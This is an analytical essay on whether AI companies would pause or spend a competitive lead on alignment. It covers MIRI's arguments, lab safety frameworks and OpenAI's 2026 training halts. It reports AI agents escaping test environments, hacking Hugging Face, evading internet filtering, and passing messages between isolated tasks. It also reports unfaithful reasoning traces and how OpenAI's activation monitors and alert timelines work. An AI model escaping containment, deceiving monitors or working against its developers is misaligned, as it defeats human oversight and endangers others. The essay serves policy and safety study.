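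Other conditions concern how people inside the organisation deal with one another. The bureaucracy has to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones while its experts disagree and it is under immense pressure to hurry. Somebody has to notice the warning signs, and may need a great deal of influence to get anyone to act on them. The team also has to avoid a split, because people who leave in a dispute can take the technology to another organisation despite good locks and confidentiality agreements.

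A long list of conditions can make almost any plan look hopeless. Suppose a lab has a 70% chance of meeting each of six conditions. If the chances are independent, it has about a 12% chance of meeting them all. If a single underlying quality such as competence decides all six, the chance stays at 70%. Soares accepted that his conditions are correlated and that the true chance of success is higher than the product. This gave him little comfort because he thought the world's general competence was low, citing the American government's response to COVID-19. He also called his list a toy model and allowed that a good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team.

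Raymond Arnold works at Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. His 2023 essay *“Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment” is organizationally hard* considers a lab that sincerely wants to be careful. The lab plans to use weak AI to help align stronger AI, and to pause whenever the next system would be too dangerous. Arnold assumed for the sake of argument that the technical part of this plan works, and asked whether an organisation could carry it out.

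Arnold argued that staff who don't believe in the danger will work around the safety rules. He also thought that the signs that it is time to pause are subtle, and that people are slow to notice facts that would force them to abandon a major plan. During a pause, managers have to find something for idle capability researchers to do. Those researchers may worry about layoffs and press for a restart, and they may also resign and continue the work at a less careful company. Arnold concluded that everyone with any power in the organisation, including the engineers, must treat being ready to stop as one of their main jobs.

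Arnold estimated how long such a change might take from a report by Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa and apparently needed eight years to reduce its rate of serious accidents. This evidence is thin, because Arnold did not know exactly what the rate measured and was not sure he believed such claims. But an AI lab could easily need longer, since hospitals find out quickly when they have harmed a patient and everyone who works there wants to avoid it.

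Training and obvious danger may not be enough to keep people careful. One commenter's wife had worked in a high-security laboratory that handled the COVID-19 virus, where the staff were highly educated and had to pass a safety exam. They still put off replacing the filters in their protective suits, and some stayed all night without proper sleep to finish experiments. The commenter thought they had relaxed because nothing bad had happened yet.

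Other commenters knew of organisations that do better. A specialist in testing said that companies designing computer chips and self-driving cars often have a testing team that is larger than the design team and has every incentive to find as many important bugs as possible. Another commenter argued that companies develop a culture of responsibility only when regulators force them to. If so, a lab's leaders probably can't make the lab adequate through good intentions alone.

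### Problems with the standard

Outsiders can check some of the six dimensions, such as whether a company screens its staff and who can overrule its safety team. They can't check alignment mindset, because only someone who already has it can recognise a deep safety measure. In practice, that meant relying on the judgement of Yudkowsky or Soares, and a lab that disagreed with them about how alignment works would almost automatically fail this test. By 2022 both men thought their own alignment research had failed, so they had no success of their own as evidence that they could recognise one.

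The standard also assumes that the decisive work happens in one project, during a limited period, under one outstanding technical lead. The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*. He expects no distinct moment at which AGI arrives, and no clear gap between the first AI that can do expert AI research on its own and the wide deployment of powerful AI agents. He also does not expect a single brilliant idea to make AI safe, and wants many imperfect layers of protection, built both before and after deployment. If he is right, a lab needs good routine safety work more than it needs a genius with unlimited influence, and it may never have the private year that Yudkowsky's secrecy rules are meant to protect.

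A low score on the six dimensions is weak evidence about whether a lab would be willing to spend its lead, since the hospitals in Arnold's example harmed patients even though they had always wanted to stop. *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* treats willingness as a separate problem. It accepts that the companies' plans to have AI do alignment research might fail even if carried out well, but also doubts that the companies will devote the resources to it when the time comes. Byrnes makes both complaints when he says that AI companies lack the ability, the culture and the time for rigorous engineering, and generally even the desire. He refers readers to *Six Dimensions*, which supports his other claims better than the one about desire.

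Bensinger argued in April 2023 that MIRI's pessimism rests mainly on strong claims about how hard it is to align AGI and to stop others from misusing it, and much less on a low opinion of the labs. It needs only weak claims about people, such as that at least one of fifty large AI companies would run a dangerous AGI if they all could. He thought that a disagreement over how reckless particular technology executives are might lead someone to estimate that a good project has twelve months instead of eight, which is still less than MIRI thought alignment needs.

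## What AI companies have done since, and what MIRI now asks for

When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote these texts, no leading AI company had stopped its most advanced training to work on safety, so they could only guess whether one would. OpenAI did so in August 2026 and again in September, and between the two halts the head of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down. How much this counts against MIRI's doubts depends on what OpenAI stopped, for how long, what it did with the time, and whether its rivals carried on.

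### What the companies promised

OpenAI made the best-known early promise in its 2018 charter, committing to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better than even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. The promise would give a leader more time, since it would have one less rival, but it doesn't apply if OpenAI itself is ahead.

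In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that was meant to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned after ten months, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

Companies now make such promises in safety frameworks, which name dangerous capabilities in advance and the safeguards the company must have before going further. When the UK government described the practice in 2023, it included being prepared to pause development if the safeguards are missing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a "Critical" capability, it also requires safeguards during development.

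These promises depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. Anthropic had promised unconditionally to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. TIME reported then that Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Under these terms, a company is most likely to stop when it has a clear lead, and it can continue if the race is close.

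### The halt of August 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it announced that Astra, a different unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the safeguards its framework requires.

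OpenAI gave the details on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, with no start date. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to check the new safeguards. Many jobs involving Astra had to wait until OpenAI could move them to more secure environments, and it moved safety and alignment work first.

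OpenAI used the time mainly for security and monitoring. It attacked its own research environments to find weak points, cut off risky jobs from the internet, and extended automatic monitoring to more of its training. Detectors now read a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and flag anything suspicious for a more thorough automated investigation. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

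Some of this monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune (2026) pointed out that such reasoning is not always a true account of a model's goals, as research by Anthropic and others has shown. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to keep models from learning to lie in this reasoning.

OpenAI had delayed releases before, keeping the full version of GPT-2 private in 2019 and holding GPT-4 back for seven months of alignment testing. But it had never before paused training on its own for safety, according to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* in mtslive, a commentator's newsletter.

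Anthropic did not join in. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, it had said its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which made any delay more expensive.

OpenAI delayed Astra only briefly. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, and by the middle of the month OpenAI had released it as GPT-6 Astra, less than six weeks after announcing the slowdown. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported concerns that it had become harder to monitor the model for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI had followed its framework, which requires safeguards against the dangers a model poses now but doesn't require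 the company to hold a model back until it understands how the model thinks. Gaining that understanding was the kind of work for which MIRI wanted a lead.

### The halt of September 2026

On 20 September another agent got out while doing a search task with an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI then widened the halt to all training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to test it. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products were unaffected. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause ended on 1 October, so the full halt lasted eleven days at most.

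Most of the work again went into containment. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI describes building an offline environment for its models and having its strongest models attack its boundaries. Those models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet, and passed messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

OpenAI also discarded some work. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that the company would not resume the affected run and would start a new one with more alignment measures. The agent had escaped even though its training already penalised such behaviour. This is a small real case of what Soares imagined in 2017, when he asked what might force a team to retrain its system.

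The same newspaper reported that Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models got out of the test environment and reached real systems. In response, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the settings of some training environments, and paused non-essential training. Anthropic gave up some speed, but it apparently continued its most important training.

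OpenAI's two halts add up to about 25 days, and the first covered only part of the company's training. In 2017, Yudkowsky thought a project needed a lead of at least a year, and 25 days is roughly 7% of that minimum. The halts were also meant to improve containment rather than alignment. Better containment makes it safer to study a model that nobody trusts yet, which MIRI's plan would also need, but it does little to reduce the months of alignment work that remain.

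The halts are still good evidence against the blunt claim that no leading lab would stop for safety. OpenAI stopped while a close rival continued, and said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays". But it had strong reasons to act, because its own models had just attacked another company and the public knew. Soares worried instead about a case in which the warning signs are ambiguous and the repair takes many months.

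*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Without that evidence, the run would normally stop. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration, since nobody can yet make as rigorous a case for an AI model as for an aircraft.

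### Slowing down together

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time than either halt provided. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment.

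That is about the length of time MIRI had in mind, but Amodei did not propose that Anthropic spend its own lead to get that time. He asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and he asked governments to seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. A coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". In the earlier inequality, a leader that pauses alone uses up *L*, the months before somebody else goes ahead, while a joint slowdown lengthens *L*. The only step Anthropic took on its own was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether it kept its commitments.

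Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more sceptical and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A slowdown that keeps every company in its place benefits the leader, so the proposal is weak evidence of willingness to give up a lead, though it may still be sincere. A few days earlier, Kahn (2026) had reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki, who worked for a competitor, also hoped the industry would slow down.

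Competition law is an obstacle to any such agreement, because a company that tries to arrange for its rivals to stop when it does risks a lawsuit. Amodei asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

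OpenAI later proposed its own shared limits, under which developers would have to show at each new capability threshold that they had adequate safeguards. It argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, and said its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold should be or how a company would pass it.

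Any agreement of this kind needs a measure of progress. OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Computing power would be easier for outsiders to check. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capability, so limiting computing power alone would slow progress less than it might seem to.

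In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, a leading company has already done some of what MIRI doubted any would do, although outsiders can't easily see how much of its lead a company has given up. Amodei still called a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

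### Forecasts that a lab will spend some of its lead

Some researchers outside MIRI built their plans around a company that uses a modest lead fairly well. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, described one such plan in 2022 in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* His imaginary company, Magma, has six months to two years before anyone else is likely to deploy transformative AI. It uses the time to train its models more carefully, test them for deception, and have AI systems check one another. Karnofsky assumed this lead without trying to predict it. In a 2023 essay, *Success without dignity*, he argued that fairly ordinary precautions might be enough, with some luck, because nobody knows that alignment is as hard as MIRI thinks.

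Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, sorted four scenarios by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). Plan A needs a strong international agreement that provides perhaps ten extra years. In Plan B, the US government helps American companies gain a lead, which lets them spend one to three years on safety. In Plan C, the leading company is two to nine months ahead and is willing to spend much of that lead on safety. In Plan D, the company is unwilling, and ten to thirty concerned employees do what they can with a small share of its computing power. Greenblatt thought Plan D more likely than Plan C. He thus largely shared MIRI's doubt that companies would be willing to spend their lead on safety, but he thought even a few months of good work would reduce the risk considerably.

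*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings. A fictional company, OpenBrain, finds evidence that its best model is working against it while its Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps using the model, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, it stops using the model, returns to an older design that reasons in readable text, and builds safer successors. The government lengthens OpenBrain's lead by giving it the computing power of the other American companies. *AI 2027* does not present this second ending as a recommendation, and the good outcome depends on the company willingly spending its lead, the government extending that lead, and alignment taking only months.

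By these standards, OpenAI in 2026 fell somewhere between Plans C and D. It stopped some of its most important work against its commercial interest, but only for weeks, and mostly to contain its models. Karnofsky and Greenblatt can accept that as a useful beginning because they think each additional month of safety work lowers the risk. A few months matter much less to MIRI, which expects the work to take years and sees no good starting point yet.

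### Why MIRI asks for a halt

MIRI had stopped looking for a good project well before these events. In March 2023, Yudkowsky argued in TIME that the six-month pause just proposed in an open letter was not enough. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In 2021 he had considered a worldwide halt too implausible to plan for. In 2023 he still didn't expect one, but thought it was worth asking for.

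Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explained the change of strategy in January 2024. MIRI now put policy first, public communication second and its own research third. It thought alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time, and it had found the public and politicians more receptive to its warnings in 2023 than it expected. It now sought an international agreement to stop progress toward AI smarter than people until humanity understood the subject far better.

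*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, compares this aim with three alternatives. In the first, private companies continue under light regulation. In the second, countries deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. In the third, the United States runs a national project to build superintelligence first. The national project is the closest to MIRI's hopes of 2017, since a state could supply the security and resources that companies lacked. But Barnett and Scher thought it would probably set off an arms race and could still lose control of what it built. They preferred a halt, and as a first step they wanted countries to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to monitor AI chips and shut down dangerous development when governments decide to.

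Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They believe nobody could make a superintelligence safe with present methods, so the "anyone" in the title includes a careful company with a long lead. They proposed a ban on owning more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

A halt would remove the need for a trustworthy project with a lead, but governments would then have to meet demands much like those MIRI once made of a single lab. They would have to recognise the danger, agree on what to forbid, and keep anyone from cheating until alignment is solved. The improvement in algorithms that Kaplan pointed to makes this harder, because fewer chips are then enough to build a dangerous system. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the limit on chips or restrict research as well. Amodei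 wants an agreement with China too, but he sees the difficulty of verifying one as a reason to keep building. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that winning the race doesn't protect anyone if the winner can't control what it has built.
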